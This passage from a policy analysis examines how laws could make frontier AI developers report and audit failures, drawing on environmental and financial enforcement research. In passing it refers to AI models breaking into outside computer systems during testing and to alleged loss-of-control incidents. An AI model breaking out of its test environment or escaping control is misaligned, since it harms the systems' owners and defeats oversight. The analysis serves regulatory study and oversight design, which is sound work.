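Independent checks also depend on developers keeping evidence. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that the state laws require developers to report incidents but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. A developer can comply with the reporting duty and still delete its transcripts after a month, so that inspectors can't check them.

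Random audits would raise p even for a developer that did no searching itself, but they would have to be large. An auditor picking transcripts at random would have had to read about 45,000 of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed in July to have a 90 percent chance of catching at least one of the six break-ins. Any particular break-in would still have had about a one-in-three chance of being in the sample. Auditors would therefore need software that reads every transcript, or a way to pick out the riskiest tests.

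Good audits could remove most of the reward for secrecy. The visible developer, with a p of 50 percent, could save $225 million a year by becoming as opaque as its rival, which has a p of 5 percent. Suppose an auditor examines both companies every year and finds 80 percent of the failures at each, independently of whether they come to light in other ways. The visible developer's p rises to 90 percent and the opaque developer's to 81 percent, so the gain from becoming opaque falls to $45 million a year.

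Without a duty to keep records, audits could leave secrecy as profitable as before. If the opaque developer keeps so few records that the auditor finds only 40 percent of its failures, its p rises to just 43 percent. The visible developer would then save $235 million by becoming opaque, slightly more than before anyone was audited.

Even with good audits, regulators would still need to offer a lower penalty for self-reporting. When p is 81 percent, the developer in the earlier example will pay to look for failures and report them only if the penalty for a reported failure is at least 21.5 percent below the full sanction. That is a modest discount compared with the 97.5 percent needed when p was 5 percent.

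### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The FRONTIER Act would require two kinds of outside check, depending on a developer's size. A "large" developer is one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. It would have to hire an auditor every year to check whether it had followed its own framework. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization". The verifier would judge whether the framework and the company's practices are good enough.

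Both could see unredacted records and interview staff. The verifier would report at least every six months, sending its findings to the government and the developer at the same time so that the developer could not soften a finished report before officials saw it. If the verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could order the developer to stop using the model.

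In both cases, however, the developer chooses who checks it. The best evidence on why this matters comes from pollution control in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where many plants must submit yearly environmental audits by outside firms. The plants normally choose and pay these firms.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year randomized trial run with the state's pollution regulator at 473 plants. About half the plants stayed under the old rules. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a flat rate from a central fund, and sent other engineers to repeat a random sample of their measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

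Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, but independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors working under the new rules were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied.

Emissions at plants under the new rules fell by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others. The reductions came mainly from the plants with the highest readings, which the regulator was most likely to penalize, so honest audits seem to have worked partly because the regulator was ready to act on them.

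We can restate these results roughly in terms of p. Under the old rules, audits exposed at most 7 of every 59 plants over the particulate limit, or 12 percent. If the 80 percent fall in false reports applied equally to particulates, audits under the new rules would have exposed about 49 of the 59, or roughly 82 percent. The plants and pollution limits were the same in both groups, and only the auditors' incentives differed.

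| | Gujarat, old rules | Gujarat, trial rules | FRONTIER Act, annual auditor | FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses the checker | The plant | Researchers, at random | The developer | The developer, from a licensed pool |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund, at a flat rate | The developer, whatever the result | Not specified, but the verifier must report its funding |
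| Who repeats the work | Nobody, as a rule | Other engineers, on a random sample | Nobody, as a rule | A licensed verifier, if the government orders it |

The FRONTIER Act bars developers from tying an auditor's pay to the audit's result, and it bars developers and auditors from holding a financial interest in each other. These rules prevent outright bribery, but an auditor who wants to be rehired next year still has a reason to please the developer.

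Licensed verifiers would have stronger reasons to be honest. The government would have to revoke a verifier's license if models the verifier had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. But AI catastrophes are rare, so a lenient verifier could approve weak safeguards for years before one exposed it. Auditors in Gujarat, by contrast, knew that another engineer might repeat their measurements within weeks. The bill would also protect licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which would remove one reason to be careful.

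The government could order an extra assessment at any time to test a verifier's findings. If it did so at random, verifiers would face something like Gujarat's repeat measurements. But the Gujarat trial changed several things at once, so it can't show whether repeat checks would have worked if plants had still chosen and paid their auditors.

Some of Gujarat's success may not carry over to AI. Two engineers measuring the same chimney should get similar numbers, but AI verifiers would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Honest experts could disagree widely about that, so a biased verifier would be hard to detect. A check on whether any model entered an outside computer system last year is much easier to repeat. This is a reason to begin with audits of past events, where a second auditor can catch the first one's mistakes.

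Paying auditors centrally would be easier to arrange than assigning them at random. Few organizations can evaluate a frontier developer, so choosing among them at random might not change much. But the government could collect money from developers and pay the auditor itself, even if there were only one. The FRONTIER Act already includes a fee on large developers to cover the cost of registering them, and Congress could extend that fee to audits.

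### Evaluators inside the companies

Some developers have given outside evaluators access without waiting for Congress to require it. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but can't veto the reports. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all test or study AI models. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says that each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

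An evaluator who can read internal records may find failures that the company missed and makes it harder for the company to hide the ones it knows about. Preparing records for an outside evaluator can also reveal failures, as when Anthropic found its fourth break-in while assembling transcripts for METR.

Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. But bank examiners work for the government, and a bank can't end the arrangement or agree on a scope that leaves out its worst business. METR may care more about its reputation than an auditor in Gujarat did about next year's contract, but it still depends on access that the developer grants voluntarily.

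Voluntary checks can also make enforcement more uneven. If evaluators raised the visible developer's p from 50 to 80 percent while its rival stayed at 5 percent, the difference in their expected penalties would grow from $225 million to $375 million a year. The companies that accept evaluators are likely to be the ones that were already more open, where checks add least. This is a strong argument for making checks compulsory and, until then, a reason for authorities not to use the evaluators' reports to choose enforcement targets.

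Government testers have a different weakness. The UK AI Security Institute, which reported one of the Claude incidents in August, isn't paid by developers. Its tests can show how a model tends to behave, which raises p for faults that appear often, but not what the model has already done on its developer's servers. For models available only from their developers, the institute also relies on the companies' cooperation to see the most capable ones before release.

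Employees know about failures that their company hides, and they can report them. Suppose 20 people know about such a failure and each has an independent 2 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one of them does is then 33 percent. If legal protection doubled each person's chance to 4 percent, the total would rise to 56 percent. Whistleblowers can therefore raise p a great deal for failures that a company conceals, but not for failures it never looked for.

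Existing whistleblower protections are limited. SB 53's whistleblower rules cover employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who finds a hidden break-in while doing other work may fall outside them. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies. The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public report an incident confidentially, but the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) mentions no protection for employees who lose their jobs for doing so.

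### What could still be uneven

Compulsory reporting would remove a developer's choice over what officials learn, but officials could still punish reports selectively. The FRONTIER Act would displace the three state laws on frontier developers but preserve laws that apply to everyone, including the consumer-protection law behind California's suit. State attorneys general could request the federal incident reports, and one could then read reports from five developers and sue only the least popular company.

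That would still be an improvement in one respect, because the official choosing which failures to act on would know about those at all five companies instead of just one. Severity, legal exposure and politics would still make enforcement uneven, and outsiders would have trouble telling which was the cause. The reports are confidential, and the yearly summary for Congress would be anonymous and aggregated, so the public couldn't compare the company that an attorney general sued with the ones it didn't sue.

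Arnold and Llerena would let developers submit anonymous, combined reports in some cases, so that governments could gather information without punishing anyone for uncovering a problem. This protects developers that disclose problems, but it keeps officials from noticing if one company has far more failures than the rest. Anonymous reports suit near misses better than break-ins, where a victim needs to know whom to hold responsible.

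A broad reporting duty could also overwhelm a small agency. If five developers each reported 80 incidents a year, the agency would receive about eight reports a week. At two days of work per report, that would take about four full-time analysts, which is manageable. If developers had to report every attempt by a model to get around a restriction, there could be thousands of reports. Arnold and Llerena suggest sorting reports by urgency. Developers would report the most severe incidents to the authorities at once. For others, they could send a simple notice and a fuller account later, or cover them in periodic reports.

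They also want agencies to have the power to investigate, because many short reports are useless to an office that can't ask questions. They list what officials still needed to know about the Hugging Face attack, including how long OpenAI took to notice it and whether there had been earlier warnings. The FRONTIER Act requires a developer to report only the date, why the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use, and leaves further details to later regulations. The Under Secretary could order an assessment after an incident, but only at a very large developer.

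The bill's size tiers would also create some unevenness. Cosponsor Scott Franklin praised the bill for focusing on "the handful of companies" that build the most powerful models, according to a statement from the Office of Rep. Obernolte. A smaller developer that had trained a frontier model would have to report incidents, but nobody would audit it, so its p would still depend on victims and employees. The Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to train equally dangerous models with less computing power, they could fall outside the law altogether until Congress changed it.

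Rules are harder to enforce against foreign developers. The FRONTIER Act covers any developer operating in interstate or foreign commerce, which could include Moonshot, but an American auditor would need access to records in China, and a court could collect a fine only from assets within its reach. If American developers had to pay for audits and for the failures those audits revealed, foreign rivals might gain an advantage similar to the one opaque developers have today.

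A duty to report known failures would rarely apply once a developer has let anyone download a model's weights. The model then runs on other people's computers, where the developer has no logs to search and may never learn of a failure. An auditor can still examine the developer's internal tests, as at any other company. Outside testing works better for open-weight models than for closed ones, because the UK AI Security Institute, a university lab or a competing developer's engineers can download one and test it without asking permission.

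## What environmental regulation shows about self-reporting and inspection

People who favor audits, lawsuits or lighter penalties for self-reports are predicting how companies will react. AI law is too new to test those predictions, but American environmental regulators have spent decades inspecting factories, fining them and reducing penalties for those that report their own violations. Economists have measured some of the results.

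The dispute over Coors's ethanol emissions was one of several in the 1990s that started an argument much like the current one about AI. The states reacted first, as Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues (2002) explain in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*. By August 2001, 25 states had given companies a privilege that kept internal environmental audits out of court, 21 had granted some immunity from penalties for violations that companies reported and corrected, and 20 had done both. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) thought these laws went too far and threatened to take back regulatory powers from states that passed them. In December 1995 it issued its own narrower offer, which became known as the Audit Policy.

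### What the Audit Policy forgives

The EPA divides a fine into two parts. One recovers the economic benefit, which is roughly what the company saved by breaking the rule. The other, the "gravity-based" part, reflects how serious the violation was. Under the self-reporting policy in EPA (2000), a company that meets nine conditions pays none of the gravity-based part. A company that meets all of them except systematic discovery, perhaps because an employee found the problem by chance, gets 75 percent off that part.

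*Should You Turn Yourself In?* (Stafford, 2007) lists the policy's conditions. The company must find the violation through an audit or a similar program, and violations found through legally required monitoring don't qualify. It must disclose the violation within 21 days of discovering it and before learning of an inspection, investigation or lawsuit. It must then repair the damage, normally within 60 days, prevent a recurrence and cooperate with the agency. The policy excludes violations that caused serious harm, broke an existing order or repeated a recent violation.

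Suppose a company saved $200,000 by skipping some required tests, and the gravity-based penalty would be $1 million. The full sanction, F, is $1.2 million, and the reduced sanction, R, is $200,000. On penalties alone, reporting is the better choice if the detection probability, p, is above about 17 percent. If the company found the violation by chance, R is $450,000, and p has to be above 37.5 percent for reporting to be the better choice.

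Few companies face odds like that. Inspectors visited about 3 percent of the country's hazardous-waste facilities in 2001. If p were 3 percent, the company in the example would report only if breaking the rule had saved it less than about $31,000. So the policy should mostly draw reports of violations that saved the company almost nothing, such as an unfiled form.

### What companies report

Pfaff and colleagues compared violations that companies disclosed under the policy between 1994 and 1999 with violations that the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5 percent of the disclosed violations and 17 percent of those the EPA found. In a 1998 newsletter, the agency publicized 600 violations that companies had disclosed, but 511 of them seem to have come from one telephone company, GTE, which had failed to report batteries containing sulfuric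 acid to local authorities.

A missing report can be serious if firefighters need to know what is inside a burning building. Pfaff and colleagues therefore looked at the fines the EPA would have charged without any discount, and these also suggested that the disclosed violations were less serious. The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because inspectors who find a paperwork violation might not open a case. But a gap of more than 70 percentage points is hard to explain that way.

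The exclusion for serious harm probably isn't what keeps the worst violations out. EHS Daily Advisor quotes the EPA as saying it refused relief on grounds of serious harm or imminent danger fewer than a dozen times from 1995 to 2020, a period in which nearly 28,000 facilities made disclosures. Either companies with serious violations rarely came forward, or the agency read the exclusion narrowly.

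Most violators appear not to have disclosed their violations. Stafford matched the EPA's list of companies that disclosed violations in 2001 with its database of 630,832 hazardous-waste facilities, and found 325 matches. Inspectors detected violations at about a third of the facilities they visited that year. They chose which facilities to visit, so the rate across all facilities was probably lower. If it was a tenth as high, about 21,000 facilities had violations, and at most 1.5 percent of them disclosed them under the policy.

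For AI, this suggests that a credit for self-reporting could lead developers to report many late summaries and missing documents but not break-ins. An official who judged the credit by the number of reports would then wrongly conclude that it had worked.

### Who reports and why

Deterrence theory implies that companies will disclose violations when they expect to be caught. Short and Toffel (2008) tested this in *Coerced Confessions*, using a dataset they built on facilities that did and did not use the EPA's Audit Policy. Facilities were more likely to disclose a violation if they had recently been inspected or subject to another enforcement measure, and also if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. The study's main weakness is that the EPA doesn't choose its targets at random. Plants that are inspected more may also have more violations to disclose, which could explain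 some of the pattern without any greater fear of being caught.

Stafford's data from the hazardous-waste program are consistent with this. Facilities that inspectors had visited in the previous five years were roughly twice as likely to disclose as those they had not visited, but the chances were tiny in both cases, at about 0.04 percent and 0.02 percent.

Helland (1998) linked closer inspection to more self-reporting by pulp and paper mills under the Clean Water Act. The law requires those mills to measure and report their discharges, so their reports aren't voluntary admissions. But mills may still report late, incompletely or not at all, and inspection seems to affect that too.

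*Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment*, by contrast, found no evidence that inspections and enforcement made companies more likely to disclose violations. It compared all 551 companies that used the Audit Policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 that the authorities had caught violating environmental law in the same period. The comparison group may explain the result. Companies that had been caught had usually attracted an inspector's attention, so comparing against them could hide the effect of inspections on other companies. The study also found that large companies were more likely than small ones to use the policy, which fits the idea that a company needs staff and money to look for its own violations.

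Differences among state laws allow a rough test of two remedies, immunity and privilege. Immunity lowers R, while privilege leaves R unchanged but protects a company from having its own audit used against it, so looking for violations raises p by less. Stafford found that facilities in states with immunity were about twice as likely to disclose violations, while privilege made no detectable difference. Among the largest producers of waste, the estimated effect of immunity was in the same direction but too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

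Privilege may still have done some good, because a company could audit more, fix what it found and tell nobody. Stafford's data on disclosures would not show this. Such a company resembles the developer in the earlier arithmetic that learns a great deal about its models and publishes little.

Experiments avoid some of these problems because the researcher sets the rules and can see every violation. *An Investigation of Voluntary Discovery and Disclosure of Environmental Violations* (Murphy and Stranlund, 2005) found in the laboratory that policies encouraging disclosure led to penalties for more violations in total, although the government uncovered fewer itself. Kaplow and Shavell's theory would predict this result, but it may not carry over to companies, because volunteers playing for small sums don't have lawyers, shareholders or a reputation to protect.

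The policy is still in use, and companies of any size can now submit disclosures through EPA's online system, eDisclosure, which resolves certain routine ones automatically. The enforcement around the policy has changed, however. *Environmental Auditing and Penalty Mitigation under the Trump Administration*, by the law firm Kelley Drye, describes an agency that now prefers compliance assistance and voluntary disclosure to an adversarial approach. *EPA's Compliance First Orientation Offers Opportunity for Regulated Entities*, by the law firm Butler Snow, advises companies in Tennessee to disclose violations while this approach lasts.

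That advice assumes R could rise again under the next administration, which is a reason to report now. But a more lenient agency may also inspect and fine less, and a company that expects p × F to fall has less reason to report. An AI developer deciding whether to trust an attorney general would face the same uncertainty, because an election every few years could change enforcement.

### How inspectors treat companies that report

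A reduced fine is worth little to a company if self-reporting brings five years of inspections. The EPA has never promised to leave companies alone after they disclose violations, and its staff disagree about how to interpret a disclosure. One inspector told Toffel and Short that a self-report would make her less suspicious of a company, while another said it would make him more suspicious because a facility that makes mistakes in one area is probably making them in others.

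In practice, companies that disclosed violations got more lenient treatment. Stafford estimated that disclosing a violation in 2001 cut a facility's chance of inspection in 2002 by about four-fifths on average. Facilities that expect an inspection are more likely to disclose, which would make disclosure appear to increase inspections. To account for this, she estimated the two decisions together, assuming that a state immunity law affects whether a facility discloses but not whether regulators inspect it. The estimate depends on that assumption and on only 325 disclosures.

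*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) found a much smaller reduction. Plants that disclosed had 17 percent fewer inspections than they otherwise would have had. The study covered 19,986 facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act, including 688 that disclosed. It matched each plant that disclosed with others in the same industry that had the same record of inspections, violations and enforcement over the previous two years, then compared how inspections changed at each plant from two years before the disclosure to five years after it.

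The two studies disagree most about companies with bad records.

| | Stafford | Toffel and Short |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Program | Hazardous waste | Clean Air Act |
| Facilities that disclosed | 325 | 688 |
| Period after disclosure | One year | Up to five years |
| Typical facility with a clean record | Chance of inspection falls from 1.57% to 0.12% | 23% fewer inspections |
| Typical facility with past violations | Chance of inspection falls from 15.33% to 0.08% | No detectable change |

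If Stafford is right, a persistent violator could avoid almost all inspections by reporting something minor. Like Pfaff and Sanchirico, she worries that companies will report small violations to distract inspectors from larger ones, but if Toffel and Short are right, inspectors aren't fooled by this.

Toffel and Short's result seems more reliable because they compare each plant with its own past and with similar plants over several years. A fall from 15 percent to almost nothing is also suspiciously large, given how few facilities disclosed. But the two studies cover different programs, and inspectors may really have behaved differently in each.

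Neither study supports the fear that regulators routinely punish companies for self-reporting by scrutinizing them more. This matters for AI, where the same fear is hard to test. The evidence also shows that an agency can reward openness without formally promising to, though companies can plan around the reward only if they know about it. Stafford suggests publicizing the lighter scrutiny to attract more disclosures, but warns that this would also attract more strategic ones.

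### Whether a self-report means real improvement

Fewer inspections make sense only if the companies that disclose have become safer. Toffel and Short measured this with "one-time releases", escapes of toxic chemicals outside normal operations, such as from a ruptured tank. They chose this measure because regular audits should catch worn equipment and lapsed training before they cause an accident.

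After disclosing, plants had 20 percent fewer of these releases than matched plants that had not disclosed, or about 0.35 fewer a year from an average of 1.7. Here too the past record mattered. Plants with clean records had 23 percent fewer releases, while the 7 percent reduction at plants with recent violations could easily have been due to chance. In the published version, Toffel and Short (2011) conclude that companies that reported themselves and committed to self-policing went on to improve both their compliance and environmental performance, so the lighter treatment they received seems to have been deserved.

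This is the best evidence that an authority can learn something useful about a company from a self-report, but it doesn't prove that reporting caused the improvement. A new manager who takes safety seriously might order an audit, disclose the results and replace the old tanks, and the matching could not account for the change of manager. Plants also report their own one-time releases, so a few of the accidents that seem to have been avoided may have gone unreported.

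The cause may not matter much to an authority deciding whom to inspect. If careful companies are the ones that report their own violations, a report is still a sign of care. Toffel and Short use the economics of signaling to explain when this works. A signal separates good companies from bad ones only if bad companies have strong reasons not to imitate it. Any company can easily adopt a code of conduct, so doing so reveals little. Admitting a violation to a regulator is risky, especially for a company with worse violations to hide.

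Generous credit has a drawback. Each reduction in R brings more companies forward, but it also makes a self-report less informative, because a company gives up less by sending it. An authority that waived all penalties for AI developers might learn about more failures but lose the ability to tell careful developers from those managing their image.

Short and Toffel later studied which companies keep their promises to police themselves. According to *Virtue or Else*, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, surveillance by regulators did more than threats of punishment to make companies follow through. Audits that a company agreed to in a settlement did not have the same benefit. If the same is true of AI and a court ordered OpenAI to monitor its agents, someone would need to check that the monitoring was more than a formality.

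### What happens when nobody is measuring

The studies so far depend on what companies and inspectors recorded. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) observed what happened when the official instruments were off.

Many American air-quality monitors collect particles only once every six days, on a schedule that the EPA publishes in advance. Zou used satellite images to compare the haze over these monitors on monitored and unmonitored days. Particle pollution was about 1.6 percent lower on monitored days, and the difference was larger when a city risked exceeding the federal limit. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments influenced the timing.

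An average of 1.6 percent is small, but it can change whether a city meets the legal limit. If ground-level pollution followed the same pattern, a city whose monitors showed it exactly at the limit would be about 1.3 percent over it. However, satellites measure particles in the whole column of air, not just the part people breathe, and they can't show which factories cut their emissions for the day.

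The finding matters for AI audits because outside evaluators usually work to an agreed scope. A developer that knows evaluators will read transcripts from one kind of test can be careful in those tests and careless elsewhere, without falsifying anything. An auditor can avoid this by choosing which tests to review after they have been run. In Gujarat, auditors who depended on plants for their next contract reported false readings, but the monitors in Zou's data may have been accurate and the public still got too favorable a picture.

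### Whether a fine on one company changes the others

Defenders of the California suit say that it will make every developer more careful. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) provides the best environmental evidence for this. It compares water pollution violation rates at American pulp and paper mills before and after state regulators fined one of the mills. An additional fine reduced violations across the state by about two-thirds in the following year. Nearly all of the reduction came from mills that had not been fined but now took the regulator more seriously. Warnings and other nonmonetary sanctions had no detectable effect.

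If mills in a state exceed their limits 6 percent of the time, one more fine would, on this estimate, lower that figure to about 2 percent. Most of the improvement would come from mills that were not fined, so looking only at the fined mill would understate the benefit.

The estimate depends partly on the mills' honesty, since the discharge figures come from their own monthly reports. The mills are unlikely to have simply invented the improvement, because falsifying those reports is a crime and inspectors take their own samples. The estimate could also be wrong if regulators issued fines in years when other things that affect discharges were changing.

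This is strong support for acting on visible failures, but it is hard to apply to AI because mills have to measure and report their discharges, whether or not the results are good. When a neighboring mill was fined, the others could lower their risk by polluting less or by illegally misreporting their discharges. A frontier developer that sees OpenAI in court can contain its models better, but it can also read fewer transcripts and publish less about them, and both are usually legal. Fining one developer could therefore lead others to disclose less instead of preventing more failures.

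Fines that rise with each offense can also change behavior. The EPA labels some plants "high priority violators" under the Clean Air Act, and these plants face more inspections and larger fines until they resolve their violations. They resemble the closely watched group in Harrington's model. In *Escalation of Scrutiny*, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) used data on plants' violations, fines and investments in pollution control to estimate the public benefit of threatening plants with that status. They calculated that without escalation, and with fines held constant, the damage from pollution would rise by 164 percent.

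The figure comes from simulating how plants would behave under a different system, because nobody has abolished the escalating one. Its accuracy depends on the assumptions about what plants know and expect. *The Clean Air Act Watch List* (2016) offers a more direct test. The EPA kept an internal monthly list of facilities to track more closely, and some of the names became public in late 2011. Being put on the list reduced a facility's probability of violating by 10 to 15 percentage points on average.

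Both studies suggest authorities are right to watch past offenders more closely. But escalation works through small violations, which give a plant's operator time to notice the rising cost and buy better equipment. An AI developer might get no such warning before a serious failure, particularly if its earlier failures were never discovered.

### Whether officials should choose their own targets

If official discretion makes enforcement uneven, one remedy is to inspect at random. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2018) tested this in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*. They worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat to double the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of plants. They assigned the extra visits at random, so officials could not choose which plants received them.

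The plants with twice as many inspections complied only slightly more. Much of the reason is that the random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits officials had chosen. When officials chose which plants to inspect, they visited half of them less than once a year, but they might visit a plant they expected to be among the dirtiest ten times. Using a model fitted to the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimated that inspections chosen by officials reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

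The experiment shows only that extra random inspections did little. The threefold advantage comes from the model, which assumes that officials aim to reduce pollution as much as they can. Still, the result complicates the case for fixing uneven enforcement by taking choices away from officials. In Friesen's theory, random selection can reduce the number of inspections needed, but officials in Gujarat knew things about the plants that random selection would have ignored.

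Regulators in Gujarat knew about plants from earlier visits and from each plant's type and size, which a plant could not conceal by publishing less. An American attorney general deciding which AI developers to investigate has little to go on except incident reports, press coverage and the developers' own safety publications. Discretion based on that information would favor companies that disclose less. If audits first gave officials comparable facts about every developer, the Gujarat result would be a good argument for then letting them decide which developers to examine more closely.

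### What carries over to AI developers

Pollution is easier to regulate than AI development because it can be physically measured. A device in a smokestack can record emissions every hour, and a satellite can check the result without the operator's consent. Regulators have no comparable way to monitor an AI developer's internal tests. Most of the evidence is on the company's own servers, so an outsider who wants to check a developer's account has to ask the developer, subpoena it or find someone its AI has harmed.

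Environmental violations are also better defined than losses of control over AI. A permit might allow a mill to discharge a set number of kilograms a day, and two inspectors with the same reading will agree on whether the mill has exceeded the limit. Loss of control has no agreed definition, so the 80 or more cases that OpenAI allegedly admitted to might have been 10 under a narrower definition or 1,000 under a broader one. Until developers count failures in the same way, an authority can't compare their totals or tell whether fining one developer has reduced failures at the others.

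Environmental regulators also have many more companies to compare. *The Impact of Inspections on Plant-Level Air Emissions* (Hanna and Oliva, 2010) reports that American authorities carry out about 20,000 inspections of manufacturing plants a year under the Clean Air Act alone. These inspections give regulators a base rate, or normal level of violations, against which to judge a particular company. If a third of similar plants are usually in violation, the chance that 10 independent plants are all clean is less than 2 percent, so a company that owned all 10 and reported no violations would look suspicious. An official who hears nothing from Google or SpaceX about break-ins during testing has no base rate to use, because only a few companies have published the results of a search for them.

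The small number of companies will also limit research. Toffel and Short needed thousands of plants to find close matches for 688 that disclosed, and still could not rule out every other explanation. With five or ten frontier developers, nobody will be able to estimate the effect of a self-report credit this way. Researchers might learn more by comparing individual tests or teams within a company, but they would need the company's cooperation.

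The findings about motives are likely to apply to AI better than the percentages do. Companies disclose more violations when they have recently been inspected, and they prefer to disclose violations that do them little harm. Neither pattern is specific to chemicals, and AI developers also have lawyers who can compare R with p × F. If anything, the preference for disclosing minor violations may be stronger in AI, because a serious failure can bring months of news coverage, which missing battery forms did not.

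Oil companies were already searching for failures on a large scale in the 1990s, using technicians and handheld instruments. Pfaff and colleagues describe how Occidental Petroleum had to monitor 140,000 points for possible leaks at four facilities in Texas, producing between four and seven million pieces of data. Anthropic reviewed about the same number of test runs in July, and software did much of the reading. A developer can therefore hardly argue that such searches are impractical.

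An AI regulator could have one advantage over the EPA: transcripts stay readable for as long as the developer keeps them, while smoke that nobody measured at the time can't be measured months later. Anthropic could find its January break-in in August because it still had the transcripts, and an auditor could do the same at any developer that had not deleted its files.

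## What financial regulation shows about disclosure and cooperation

An AI developer's hidden failures are more like false accounts than factory smoke, because most of the evidence is in the company's own records. American financial regulators have long promised lighter treatment to companies that come forward. Researchers tested whether regulators keep this promise and found that companies that investigate themselves are more likely to face charges but pay less when they do.

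### What authorities promise

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices what American public companies tell investors. It took action against a former controller at a subsidiary of Seaboard Corporation for making the company's accounts inaccurate and covering it up, but it did not act against Seaboard itself. The Seaboard Report (SEC, 2001) explains why. Within a week of learning about the problem, Seaboard's internal auditors had done a first review and the news had reached the board's audit committee. The board authorized an outside law firm to investigate. Four days later the company dismissed the controller and two supervisors, and the next day it told the SEC and the public that it would restate (correct and republish) its accounts. It also gave the SEC its interview notes and claimed no legal privilege over the facts it had found.

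In the Seaboard Report, the SEC listed 13 sets of questions it would consider in later cases, including who uncovered the misconduct and whether the company volunteered information that officials might not have found themselves. Credit could range from no action to favorable language in the settlement documents. But the SEC promised nothing, and warned that a company could meet every criterion and still face charges. Companies therefore learned that the reduced sanction, R, could be lower than the full sanction, F, but not by how much. In April 2002, six months after the report, the SEC fined Xerox $10 million, an unheard-of sum at the time, and cited the company's lack of cooperation, according to the magazine CFO.

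The Department of Justice, which prosecutes federal crimes, makes a firmer offer. On March 10, 2026, the Department of Justice announced its first corporate enforcement policy for the whole department. It covers all corporate crime except antitrust offenses, which have a separate leniency program. Under the current version, which the Department of Justice's *Voluntary Self Disclosure and Monitor Selection Policies* summarizes, prosecutors will decline to prosecute a company if four conditions hold:

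- the company voluntarily disclosed the misconduct to the appropriate part of the department;
- it cooperated fully with the investigation;
- it fixed the problem promptly and appropriately;
- there were no aggravating circumstances.

Aggravating circumstances include widespread or especially serious misconduct and repeat offenses, according to Davis Polk, though prosecutors can still decline to prosecute a case that involves them.

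The policy defines "voluntary" narrowly. According to *New DOJ corporate enforcement and voluntary disclosure policy brings uniformity* (McCullough, Moss and Moore, 2026), the company must come forward before there is an imminent threat of discovery, must have had no earlier duty to disclose, and must report to the Justice Department itself. National Law Review's *Firms May Avoid DOJ Prosecution With Voluntary Self-Reporting* (2026) notes that a company can still qualify after a whistleblower has gone to the department first, if it reports within 120 days of receiving the whistleblower's internal complaint.

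Under the condition about earlier duties, an AI developer could lose credit for reporting an incident because California law already required it to report. To keep the credit, the developer might need to argue that a duty to tell the state's emergency office is not a duty to tell federal prosecutors.

A company that avoids prosecution still has to give up its profits from the offense and compensate victims, much as the EPA makes companies repay what they saved by not complying. Bosch, the German technology company, avoided prosecution but agreed to pay $36 million over exports to the Chinese company Huawei, according to Law360's *Bosch Receives First DOJ Declination Under New Policy*.

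Companies that narrowly miss the conditions usually get a non-prosecution agreement lasting less than three years and a fine 50 to 75 percent below the bottom of the federal sentencing guidelines range. Prosecutors decide case by case for everyone else.

Suppose the guideline fine for an offense is $100 million. A company that reports the offense pays nothing if its report qualifies, and $25 million to $50 million if it narrowly misses. If the company thinks it has an even chance of qualifying, it expects to pay between $12.5 million and $25 million on average. If it stays silent and prosecutors have only a 10 percent chance of discovering the offense themselves, it pays $10 million on average. So a company that can't tell whether it will qualify may not come forward, even under a generous policy.

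On December 3, 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) issued guidance on how prosecutors will judge compliance programs at companies that develop or use what the department calls "Super Intelligence". According to *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026), the memo creates no new legal duties. Under the guidance, prosecutors may credit a good program even if it failed to prevent misconduct, and finding a problem early enough to fix and report it is strong evidence that the program works. This is the closest any American authority has come to offering AI developers credit for detecting problems internally.

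The memo also says that unplanned AI behavior doesn't by itself create criminal liability, and that prosecutors will consider whether a company was willfully blind. That gives a developer a reason not to ignore clear signs of a break-in. The willful blindness standard probably wouldn't apply to a developer that didn't routinely search its transcripts, since it usually requires deliberately avoiding a fact one already strongly suspects.

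These policies don't bind state attorneys general or the Federal Trade Commission, which have taken most of the official action over AI incidents so far. A developer could persuade federal prosecutors not to charge it and still face a suit like California's.

### How the SEC treated companies that spoke up

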